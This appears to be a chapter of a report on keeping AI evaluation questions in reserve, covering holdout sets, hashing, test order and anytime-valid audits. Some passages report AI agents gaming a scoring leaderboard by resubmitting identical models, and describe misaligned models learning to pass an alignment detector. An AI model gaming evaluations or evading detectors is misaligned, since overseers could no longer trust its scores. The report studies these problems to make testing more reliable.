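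Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of matching difficulty by studying 120 contests on the website Kaggle. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest but their private scores only at the end. Overfitting to the public part would make their private scores lower than their public ones. Even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions, the two scores stayed close, and any overfitting typically added less than one percentage point to the public scores of the best submissions.

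Most of the exceptions had either a very small test set (the public part of one had 90 examples) or a split that wasn't random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive reuse. Many tests of language models, including ARC-AGI-2, are far smaller, so the Kaggle results are weak evidence that those tests can be reused safely.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested a reason why reuse often does little harm. If people look at a test score only to see whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder.

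Neither the theory nor these studies cover a developer that trains on the test questions themselves. The formulas are based on the number of models that could result from a series of verdicts or scores. The full text of a thousand questions holds far more information than a hundred verdicts, and a model that has memorised the answers can score 100% on its first submission, whatever its true accuracy. The Kaggle contestants never had the answers to the test. The image researchers mostly tuned their settings to the test scores, and Recht and colleagues treat training directly on the test as the extreme case. If the questions may be in the training data, the evaluator can't rely on any of the limits in the table.

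### Keeping the choice of tasks unpredictable

A developer that never sees the questions can still learn which subjects the evaluator tests. If the evaluator only ever tests medicine and law in English, the developer can neglect other subjects and languages and still get a high score. That score will be accurate for what the test covers. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer.

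In this framework, a task is any measure of performance, such as accuracy on one kind of question. The evaluator wants the AI model to do well on all tasks, weighted by how much each matters to society, but knows only some of them. The developer may know of others. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then trains a model to get the highest score it can, and the evaluator runs the test.

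If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best outcome for society when the evaluator is unaware of some tasks. They propose choosing one task at random from a private collection instead. The developer's best strategy is then to do well on average across all the tasks it thinks might come up, including ones the evaluator hasn't thought of.

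Their main theorem limits the loss to society to 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs and what matters to society, where B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. If the developer expects each task with exactly the weight society gives it, the distance is 0 and the developer builds the best possible model for society. The distance is 1 if the two sets of weights don't overlap at all. Since the loss can never exceed B, the theorem gives no useful limit once the distance passes a quarter. The result also depends on the developer overestimating the evaluator. A developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator has only English questions will still neglect other languages.

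One random task gives a noisy score, so an evaluator would normally use several. But the developer learns more from each one about what the evaluator tends to test. After t rounds with k tasks each, the loss is at most 4B·kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that exist. If 400 tasks exist and each round uses four, the fraction kt/(kt + N) is about 9% after ten rounds and 50% after a hundred. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, it shows that the loss stays small at first but doesn't prove that it becomes large later.

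New questions of the same kind do not solve this problem, because the developer has learned which kinds to expect. The evaluator has to find what its tests miss, for example from users' reports of failures, and add tasks of those kinds. Truong and colleagues show that the loss then falls towards a level that depends on how well the evaluator finds and fills the gaps. If each correction replaces a tenth of the mix of tasks, the part of the limit that comes from the original gaps shrinks to about a third in ten rounds.

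They tested these predictions in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. They estimated eight underlying skills from the results of 48 AI test takers on 13,542 questions, then built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of these tasks, which covered four of the skills. The simulated developer divided a fixed capacity among all eight. When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the four skills they didn't cover. With random testing, a developer that knew of nearly all the skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its mix of tasks, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss peaked and then fell.

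The simulation used real test results, but no real company took part, so it shows that the mathematics works with realistic data but not whether developers would respond this way. The paper recommends a number of tasks per round that balances noise against leakage. For a pool of 400, a correction rate of a tenth and the noisiest possible scores between 0 and 1, its formula gives three or four tasks per round. An evaluator would have trouble keeping up that rate of correction. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public collection of tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

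### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

When a model fails a test, its developer can discard it and train another, or train the same model until it passes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that discarding the model preserves far more of the test's value. Its example is a test of whether a model is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developer intended.

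Suppose a developer has a list of training methods, of which 10% produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the developer picks methods at random and discards every model that fails, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer would need to train five or six models on average to get one that passes.

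If the developer instead adds the test to the training process, the post estimates that the chance stays at about 10%. It assumes that a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass, so training would make that change without changing the model's goals.

Rejecting a finished model conveys one bit of information, while training adjusts the weights thousands of times in whatever direction improves the result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar contrast for individual replies. If a system generates n replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, any particular kind of reply becomes at most n times as likely as before, whereas training the weights has no such fixed limit. Wahi adds that selection can still do harm if replies that fool the scorer are already fairly common.

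The 50% figure depends heavily on the starting assumptions. In the post's more pessimistic case, 1% of methods work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Developers also usually choose their next method based on earlier results rather than at random, according to the post, which brings back the problem of adaptive reuse.

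Commenters objected that the methods on the list would probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that none works and an even chance that a fifth do. On average 10% still work, but if the developer keeps trying until a model passes, the chance that this model is aligned falls from 50% to about 35%. If none of the methods works, some misaligned model will eventually pass by luck, like the 27 unsafe versions in the earlier example. A long run of failures before the pass should lower confidence further, because it is evidence that none of the methods works.

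A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on the test can sometimes be the better choice. A company may not be able to afford to discard several expensive models. Training on the test early, before a model can easily fake its answers, might also make the model more likely to end up aligned. If that raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than the 50% it got from rejecting models, even if every model then passed and the test no longer distinguished aligned models from misaligned ones. The reply still recommends keeping the test out of training when the only goal is to measure whether a model is aligned.

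## Keeping part of the test in reserve

If a developer may have trained on a test, an evaluator needs questions that the developer has never received. The evaluator can write more questions than the first test needs and keep the rest off every outside server. Laboratories that test physical evidence similarly keep some of it in reserve, because their tests also use up the material.

### Split samples in crime, sport and medicine

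A DNA test destroys the material it analyses. US government guidance, *Retention of Samples for Future Testing*, therefore advises laboratories to split a sample whenever possible, test only as much as a reliable result requires and keep the rest. Opposing counsel can then have another laboratory repeat the test, and the first laboratory can start again if it makes a mistake. Laboratories can also retest the sample if better methods become available. Many samples that were inconclusive under an early technique called RFLP later helped to clear people when laboratories retested them with a newer one, PCR. Retesting was impossible where RFLP had used up the whole sample.

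Laboratory staff at the Oklahoma State Bureau of Investigation (OSBI) try to preserve at least half of a stain. They get written permission from the police officer on the case or the district attorney's office before using up a sample. Neither represents the defendant, who may have the most to lose.

In sports drug testing, an athlete's urine goes into two sealed bottles, A and B. The laboratory analyses A and leaves B sealed. If A tests positive, the athlete can ask for an analysis of B, and the finding is invalid if B does not confirm it.

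US drug rules require similar reserves. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), manufacturers must keep a reserve sample from each lot of an active ingredient, with at least twice the amount needed for all the required tests. Officials who take a food or drug sample must collect at least twice the amount they expect to need, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

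Stricter rules apply to bioequivalence studies, which check whether a generic drug behaves in the body like the brand-name product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced these rules in November 1990 to deter bias and fraud. Less than two weeks earlier, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet, it had emerged that samples supporting the company Bolar's application for a generic version of the drug Dyazide were really the brand-name product. If Bolar's study used the same material, it compared the brand-name drug with itself.

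The FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024), most of which is still a draft, sets out who should choose and keep the reserve. The manufacturer ships the drug to the testing site without setting any aside. The site picks the reserve at random before giving the drug to anyone and keeps it, so the manufacturer cannot swap it. The site should not normally use leftovers as the reserve, because inspectors have found that too little may remain. A 1993 FDA rule requires enough material to repeat all the release tests five times, though the agency now tolerates smaller amounts under certain conditions. Inspectors still often find no reserve at the site, in many cases because the site has sent it back to the manufacturer.

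DNA testing is an imperfect comparison for AI testing. A DNA test consumes the evidence, whereas an AI test leaves the model intact and uses up the questions. Two halves of a bloodstain contain the same DNA, but two sets of questions are alike only on average, and only if they are divided well. Questions can also go out of date while they are held in reserve.

### Reserves that AI test-makers keep

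The nonprofit MLCommons runs AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to prompts about dangers such as violent crime, suicide and weapons. MLCommons had suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as the test required. It drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, a practice set for developers and a confidential official set for grading (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). It also keeps prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set while watching for overfitting. A trial with Google's Gemini used prompts from this reserve (see the section on testing closed models).

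The public can't see the official prompts, but the company under test might be able to. MLCommons explains in its FAQ for version 1.1 that it sends the prompts to the system being tested, which may run on the vendor's own server. The vendor receives a grade report but no list of the prompts its system failed. MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data by accident. If that happened, MLCommons would need the prompts it holds in reserve.

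In *NitiBench+*, a test of Thai law, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) divide 1,670 court cases from 17 areas of law into three parts. They publish 498 cases, use a hidden set of 500 to rank models, and keep the other 672 to replace the hidden set if it leaks.

Those 672 cases have already had some exposure. Anthropic's Claude models selected them and turned them into test items. Thirteen open-weight models then answered all 1,670 on the researchers' own machines, which exposed nothing, but models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI graded the answers. All three companies also have models in the ranking. They may have kept none of this material, but an outsider can't be sure. The reserve is more reliable for testing models from other developers.

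The reserve is also too small in some areas of law. The hidden set takes 29 or 30 cases from each area, and the published set has the same design. Securities and finance has only 56 cases, so these two sets take nearly all of them. By subtraction, about eight of the 17 areas have too few cases left for a third set of the same design. The full ranking gives each area equal weight, so a replacement set would have to drop those areas or rely on a handful of cases in each.

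GIM (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) is a set of 820 reasoning problems from Meta. The team published 615 of them and kept 205 private to check whether models have memorised the public ones, much as researchers did for GSM8k with GSM1k. They report only overall results on the private problems, so that nobody can work out the questions from individual scores. If there is good evidence that models have memorised a public problem, the team plans to retire it and recalculate the scores from the rest.

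Meta runs GIM on its competitors' models through APIs, under agreements that the data will not be used for training. The private problems are therefore a second test in regular use, and none are kept unused for later. Meta's evaluation team holds these problems, and Meta's own Muse Spark model appears in the ranking, so a sceptic would have to trust the team to keep them from the colleagues who train Muse.

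The ARC Prize Foundation has public puzzles, semi-private ones that it sends to outside companies, and private ones for its competition. If a model did much better on the semi-private puzzles than on equally hard private ones, that would suggest the semi-private ones had leaked. The foundation can make this comparison only for models that it can run without sending the private puzzles to a developer.

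FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, became controversial because of OpenAI's access to it. OpenAI had funded the collection, but many people learned this only after the company announced a record score for its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. The score may have been honest, but OpenAI could not establish that by running its own test on problems it already had. To check the company's results independently, Epoch relied on a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen.

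### A worked example

Suppose the evaluator in the opening example had sent only 600 of the 1,200 questions to the developer and divided the rest into two reserves of 300. The first score and any later score from a reserve would have been less precise than a score from all 1,200. The table shows the 95% margin of error for a model that can answer 80% of such questions. The last column is for safety tests, where evaluators hope to see no failures. It gives the highest true failure rate that would still be plausible, at the same confidence level, after a test with no failures.

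| Questions used | Margin at a true score of 80% | Failure rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (everything) | 2.3 points | 0.25% |
| 600 (first test) | 3.2 points | 0.5% |
| 300 (one reserve) | 4.5 points | 1% |

Splitting the questions reduces the first test's precision by less than a point. It is a bigger problem if the evaluator is looking for rare failures. AILuminate gives its top grade only to models that break its rules in fewer than 0.1% of responses, and a reserve of 300 prompts is too small to establish a rate that low.

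The score on one reserve must differ from the first score by about 5.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The evaluator would detect a true change of that size only about half the time, and would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true change of about 8 points. Opening both reserves together lowers this threshold from 5.5 points to 4.5, but leaves nothing for a third test.

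If some questions had been held in reserve, the second evaluator in the opening example, who saw the score rise from 60% to 80%, could also have tested the new version on 300 unseen questions. A score near 80% on those would suggest real improvement, and a score near 60% would suggest memorised answers. With 300 questions, the margin of error is small enough to tell the two apart easily.

Partial memorisation is harder to catch. If a model that gets 80% on new questions has memorised a quarter of the old ones, it will score 85% on the old set. That 5-point gap is too small for one reserve to detect reliably.

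### Dividing the questions

The evaluator should divide the questions before the first test. Otherwise the reserve may end up with the questions that were easiest to spare. Drawing the reserve at random prevents anyone from choosing convenient questions, but the mix of topics and difficulty can still be uneven. If 120 of the 1,200 questions are about medicine, a random set of 300 could easily contain as few as 21 of them or as many as 39. Stratified splitting avoids this by sorting the questions by topic and difficulty, then drawing at random within each group, so that each reserve gets exactly 30 medical questions.

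The NitiBench+ results suggest that stratified splitting works well. For the 13 models that answered every case, scores on the hidden and published sets differed by 0.05 points on average and by at most 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 10. The models also ranked in almost the same order on both sets.

Near-duplicates need more care. Akarajaradwong and colleagues allowed only one case from each group that raises the same legal question into the hidden set. They kept the rest of that case's group out of the published set, so any others must be in the reserve. If the hidden set leaks, a model that has learned its answers will have an advantage on those reserve cases. Setting aside whole groups of similar questions would avoid this.

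An evaluator can check that two sets are equally hard by running several open-weight models on both, offline. The grading must be done offline too. NitiBench+ kept its 13 local models away from outside servers but sent their answers to commercial models for grading.

### Who keeps the reserve and when to open it

The developer should not hold the reserve, for the same reason that the FDA wants the testing site to keep drug samples. The first evaluator is the obvious choice, but anyone who accuses that evaluator of a mistake will want questions from another source. In the 1,200-question example, the evaluator could keep one reserve and give the other to an independent body before the first test. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) similarly lets a contract laboratory store its drug samples with an independent third party, as long as the laboratory tells the study's sponsor where they are.

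MLCommons is a separate organisation, but employees of AI companies helped to develop its AILuminate benchmark. MLCommons answers that its directors owe their duties to the organisation, and that several outside suppliers wrote the prompts. These safeguards make favouritism less likely, but an organisation with no members from the industry would be easier to trust with the reserved part of the test.

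Whoever holds the reserve should record which companies have received which questions. Sending 300 questions to one developer does not use them up for testing another developer's model, unless they leak further. With a good record, the same reserve could be used to test each company's models once.

The holder also needs rules, agreed before the first result, for when to open the reserve. Sensible grounds include signs of a leak, a dispute over the first score, and a developer's claim to have fixed a serious fault. If the holder decides case by case, it may waste the reserve on small doubts or refuse to open it when the result could be embarrassing.

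Waiting for proof of a leak before opening the reserve works poorly, because evaluators rarely get proof. Even a gap between public and private scores, which would suggest a leak, may disappear if both sets have leaked. The holder could instead open a small part of the reserve at fixed intervals and see whether models do worse on the fresh questions than on the old ones.

Any such alarm also needs a realistic threshold. Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose public and private scores differ by more than two standard errors. Based on their published margins of error, that is roughly 0.12 points on GIM's ability scale, where the strongest and weakest models are about 3 points apart. But the median gap was already 0.13 among 47 clean model configurations, meaning ones that could not have seen any of the problems. Unless the team uses a larger standard error here, the rule would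 flag about half of all clean models. A better threshold would be 0.45, since only about 5% of the clean configurations had a larger gap.

In doping control, an athlete who fails on the A sample can ask for the B sample to be tested, and a negative B cancels the finding. This protects innocent athletes from laboratory errors. The same rule would suit AI safety testing poorly because it would give an unsafe model a second chance to pass by luck. Evaluators can avoid this by combining the results of both tests instead of letting the second replace the first.

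### Proving that nobody has changed the reserve

A developer that does badly on the reserve may suspect that the evaluator made it harder after the first test. The evaluator can rule this out with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The procedure has four steps:

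1. The evaluator puts the questions, correct answers and marking rules for each reserve into one file.
2. It adds a long random string to the file, so that nobody can confirm a guess at the contents by computing the hash of the guess.
3. It publishes the hash, with the date, before the first test.
4. When someone opens the reserve, they compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The file should include the answers, because otherwise an evaluator could change the marking without changing the questions. If a reviewer later finds a wrong answer, the evaluator can publish the correction and report the score with and without it. An evaluator who hashes each question separately, with its own random string, can prove that one question is unchanged without revealing the others.

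A hash cannot show that the questions have stayed secret, because copying a file does not change its hash. It also cannot show that the split was fair, since the evaluator might have put the hardest questions in the reserve from the start. To prevent that, the evaluator can first publish a hash of the full list of 1,200 questions and then use a later public lottery draw to decide which questions go where. Once all the questions are public, anyone can check the split.

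### Keeping the questions current

Some correct answers change while the questions are held in reserve. The predecessor of NitiBench+ used Thai law as it stood in 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the current text. NitiBench+ avoids this by dating each case and marking answers against the law in force on that date. Where that isn't possible, an evaluator can recheck the reserved questions before using them and remove any that are outdated. Whoever does this should not have seen any model's answers, or they could remove the questions that a favoured model gets wrong.

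Questions kept secret can still become too easy. Patel and colleagues cite a study of 60 benchmarks in which private test sets resisted saturation, the point where the best models all score near the top, no better than public ones. Expert-written tests stayed useful for longer. An evaluator who expects rapid progress should therefore include in the reserve some questions that no current model can answer.

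Refilling a reserve takes a lot of work. Each GIM problem took about 11 hours, including writing, marking rules and review. At that rate, 300 new questions would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's time. The evaluator can add new questions to the reserve as older ones move into use, and publish the oldest once they are no longer used. AILuminate ties each official score to a numbered release of the test, so readers can tell which scores came from the same prompts.

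New problems may be harder or easier than the ones they replace. GIM uses a statistical model that estimates each problem's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, so scores remain comparable when some problems change. But the evaluator can estimate a new problem's difficulty only by having models attempt it. Running open-weight models offline would keep the problem secret, though their results may not accurately predict how hard it is for the strongest closed models.

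### Flaws that a reserve shares with the first test

If the evaluator has misunderstood the subject, or 5% of the answer key is wrong, a reserve from the same pool will have the same problem. Two similar scores would then show that the test gives consistent results, but not that it measures the right thing. Likewise, splitting a contaminated DNA sample produces two contaminated halves.

A separate team could write one of the reserves from the same description of what the test should measure. Agreement between the scores would then be stronger evidence, because two teams would be less likely to make the same mistakes. If the scores disagreed, the evaluator would not know at first whether the model had learned the old answers or the new questions were harder, a problem Zhang and colleagues had to solve when they built GSM1k. An evaluator with two reserves could take one from the original pool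 to detect memorisation and commission the other independently to detect flaws in the test.

A developer can also prepare for a type of question without seeing the reserve. For example, MLCommons asks developers not to train on AILuminate's practice prompts, but lets them use the prompts repeatedly in-house to align a system to the test. The official and reserve prompts are of the same kind, so a system that is good only at that kind would do well on all of them. An independently written reserve or the unpredictable choice of tasks described in the previous section would be a better check.

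Keeping questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. NitiBench+ and GIM partly solve this by publishing a large share of their questions along with the marking rules. If the public share is a random sample from the same pool, reviewers can use it to estimate how many hidden questions are faulty. For example, if they check 100 public questions and find four wrong answers, the error rate among the hidden questions is probably between 2% and 10%. Reviewers still wouldn't know which hidden questions were faulty, so a developer disputing a narrow failure would need a trusted reviewer to inspect the actual questions.

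## Who tests first and in what order

An evaluator with a public test and 300 secret questions can lose evidence by running them in the wrong order. If it starts with the secret questions and reports the failures, the developer may change the model, and the public test then measures a different model. The evaluator also can't use the same secret questions to check the change. Starting with the public test loses no evidence, because the developer already had those questions.

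Public tests are still weak evidence. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommends replacing a coding test that the company published in August 2024, because it has become increasingly contaminated. Evaluators should not draw conclusions from a good score on such a test, but a bad score can reveal an obvious fault before they use up secret questions on the model.

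### Developer first, outsider first or both at once

If the developer tests first, an outsider can review the work without using any of its own test questions. METR did this for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. It recommended changes to the company's risk experiments and published a summary that included OpenAI's response. The developer can also fix simple faults before anyone uses a secret test set. But the developer chooses the tests, and a reviewer may never hear about one that went badly.

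If the outsider tests first, the developer has had no chance to adjust the model to anyone's results. But the outsider, who often has only a short access window, may use up secret questions on a version that the developer replaces a week later. The outsider still depends on the developer for information. Before the release of GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, its evaluator. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

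If two testers work at the same time on separate questions, neither result can influence the other, and they can investigate a disagreement while the snapshot is still available. However, dividing the questions makes each score less precise. When scores are near 60%, the two must differ by about 8 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation if each tester has 300 questions, or about 5.5 points if each has 600.

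For most tests, the developer should go first, using public questions and its own questions. The outside tester should then use secret questions before the developer learns any of the outside results. Testing at the same time makes more sense when people already distrust the developer's figures and there are plenty of questions.

### METR's development and test tasks

In 2024 METR published guidelines for measuring what a model could do with moderate extra effort, such as better tools or further training. The evaluator improves the model's performance on a development set, then runs a separate test set. METR's main addition to this familiar split is a rule for failures that turn up during the final test:

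- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on almost any task. For example, a bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses a task when a little training would remove the refusal. The evaluator fixes these even during the final test, or counts the run as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the development set but leaves them alone in the final test.
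- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that could cause trouble on other tasks. An agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of its budget. The evaluator can treat these as spurious, or work on them only in the development set.

These rules push scores up, because METR wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability. If the score falls after an evaluator excludes or repeats runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set may mean the evaluator has tuned too closely to the development tasks.

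The evaluator decides which failures are spurious after seeing them, which leaves room for bias. METR therefore suggests that a third party read the transcripts and check the reason for each remaining failure. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

METR now uses a similar routine to estimate the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose the agent software and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run each task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 runs. Repeating a task on the same snapshot shows how much the results vary and exposes no new tasks. When METR tests an open-weight model through a hosting company, it requires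 a company that can run the model without retaining data, because some tasks are private.

METR uses the same tasks to test one model after another, so its test set is not a reserve. METR would also struggle to set aside a reserve of the hardest tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Holding back half of those would leave 15 or 16 for the first test.

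The update also shows why a retest needs the same version of the test. METR's estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs. Someone who compared an old estimate for one version of a model with a new estimate for the next version could mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the model.

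### Separate tests for improving and judging a model

A 2026 project in Anthropic's fellowship programme used some tests to improve models and others to judge the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that correct ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

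For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and send it to a separate evaluator program for scoring. Three to five benchmarks guided the search. The agents knew what these benchmarks measured but never saw the test questions. Their score on each was the share of the possible improvement that they had achieved:

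(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as one half. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

The researchers withheld one more benchmark for each fault from the agents. On all ten, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model. The researchers then used these held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test to judge the chosen ones. They used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model generates scenarios and talks to the model under test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

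Each agent had to describe its method before training, and the system froze the description before any result came in. The agents still found ways to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The check for side effects was less sensitive. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but with 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, they could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. A developer that fixes a safety fault could likewise damage something else and still pass a retest that covers only the fault.

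Anthropic's models served as researcher, monitor, auditor and judge, so the project shows how to separate tests but is not independent evidence about the models. In a further experiment, the researchers dropped that separation, and Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to improve the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri's fresh scenarios make memorisation unlikely, but the best of more than 50 attempts may partly reflect luck or the way Petri's judge scores. A different audit would give better evidence of how safe the resulting model is.

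### A sequence from first test to retest

An evaluator can combine these practices so that the developer gets to fix faults and outsiders can still check the fixes.

| Step | Reason for its place | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the snapshot and configuration | A change during the test would mix results from different systems | Bucknall and colleagues propose version identifiers; freezing the configuration is reasoning |
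| 2. Write down the claim and pass mark | An evaluator who knows the score could choose a mark to suit it | Reasoning; Chen and colleagues freeze descriptions of methods, not pass marks |
| 3. Run public and reusable tests | They reveal bad settings and obvious faults without using secret questions | METR proposes starting with a development set; using public tests for it is reasoning |
| 4. Run the secret set | The evaluator has finished tuning | METR proposes a separate test set |
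| 5. Record the result | Nobody can quietly change it once talks with the developer begin | Reasoning |
| 6. Show the developer the failures and let it fix them | The first result is already safe | Reasoning |
| 7. Retest on reserve questions | Old questions cannot distinguish a narrow fix from a general one | Reasoning |

The evaluator can record the result without disclosing it by publishing a hash of the score and marked answers. In a related case, METR (2026) kept its first verdict on record. It reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published both reviews, each with an appendix explaining how they differed.

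Before using the reserve, the evaluator should rerun the prompts that the old version failed. In the earlier example, a model gave dangerous medical advice on 40 of 200 prompts. If the new version still fails several of those 40, the fix has not worked, and the evaluator has learned this without using any fresh prompts. If it passes all 40, the evaluator can test it on 200 reserve prompts of the same kind. A fix that worked only on the original prompts would leave about 40 failures. If there were no failures, the true failure rate would probably be below 1.5%. A fix that halved the failure rate would be harder to confirm, and the evaluator would detect it with 200 new prompts about four times in five.

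If the model fails the retest, the developer will want another try, and each extra try makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a model passes if it gets through 299 prompts without a failure. A model that fails on 1% of such prompts has a 5% chance of passing on a single try, but a 14% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

The evaluator can offset this by making later tests harder to pass. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, compare several ways to limit such errors. In the version of "α-spending" that they simulate, each test uses half of the remaining risk. With a total risk of 5%, the first three tests could use 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.625%. The model would then have to get through 368, 437 and 505 prompts without a failure, for a total of 1,310 instead of 897. An evaluator with a small reserve should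 therefore agree in advance how many retests it will allow.

### When the developer needs the failures immediately

Withholding failed prompts from the developer can delay a safety fix. Recording the result by computing and publishing a hash takes minutes, but an evaluator may want to withhold the prompts for weeks so that it can reuse them. In the meantime, the evaluator can send a summary, for example that the model gave dangerous advice on a fifth of the questions about children's doses. The developer can then write its own prompts on the subject and start working on a fix. That fix may even be more general, because the developer hasn't seen the failed prompts and can't simply correct those answers.

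A summary is not enough when a failure depends on exact wording. If a particular string switches off a model's refusals, the developer needs that string to reproduce the fault. It also needs the model's replies to dispute the marking properly. If the public is already using a model that could seriously hurt someone, a clean retest is not worth a delay. The evaluator should hand over the prompts and retest later with others it has held in reserve. If it has no reserve, it should still hand over the prompts and accept weaker evidence that the fix works.

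Withholding failures also protects little if the developer has kept the prompts and replies in its logs, since its own staff can mark them.

### Audits that can stop at any time

An evaluator can save questions by sending them one at a time and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. But with an ordinary significance test, an evaluator who recalculates the result after every answer and stops the first time it looks significant will eventually fail even a model without the fault. An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, no matter how often the evaluator checks the result or when testing stops.

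Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply such tests to the search for weak spots. The claim under test is that the model answers at least a share q correctly in every sizeable group of questions. In their experiments, "sizeable" means at least 5% of all questions. The evaluator picks a group that it suspects is weak, draws a question from it at random and marks the answer. It can use the results so far to choose the next group. After t answers, the simplest version of their statistic is

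E_t = ∏ p(Y_k; q − δ) / p(Y_k; q), for k = 1 to t

Y_k is 1 if answer k is right and 0 if it is wrong. p(Y_k; q) is the probability of Y_k if the model is right with probability q, and δ is how far below q the evaluator expects the weak group's accuracy to be. E_t is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the model. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, whatever the bets and whenever the game ends. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-process. If the claim is true, the chance that E_t ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so an evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can stop and report a fault when E_t reaches 20.

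Suppose q is 85% and δ is 25 points. A wrong answer multiplies E_t by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.7. Four wrong answers in a row are enough to stop the test. The evaluator will need about eight questions on average if the model gets 40% right in the weak group, and about 20 if it gets 60% right. A conventional test would need 27 questions to have a 90% chance of detecting the weakness when the model gets 60% right, and would use all 27 even if the model failed nearly every one. An evaluator with a reserve of 300 questions could often find a serious fault and still have more than 270 left.

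These averages assume that the evaluator already knows where to look. Zhou and colleagues simulated a model with a weakness in chemistry, using 448 science questions. An auditor that knew about the weakness could detect it in 15 to 25 answers, while auditors that had to discover it did worse. The researchers' best version of the statistic adjusts δ as results come in and allows for a learning period at the start.

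The researchers also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories from only the text of the notes, the task descriptions and the results so far.

Stopping early saves questions only when a model fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that until the auditor has used up a budget set in advance, no anytime-valid test can pass a good model more often than it would wrongly pass a bad one. An auditor that has found nothing after 30 questions might still find a weak group with the 31st. The budget in the main experiments was 40 questions, and good models often needed many more.

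A pass means only that this auditor found no fault. Auditors with weak search methods often passed models in which the researchers had planted a fault. Searching a closed model can also leak information, because a developer that reads its logs can see which topics the evaluator kept returning to.

### Several evaluators sharing one set of questions

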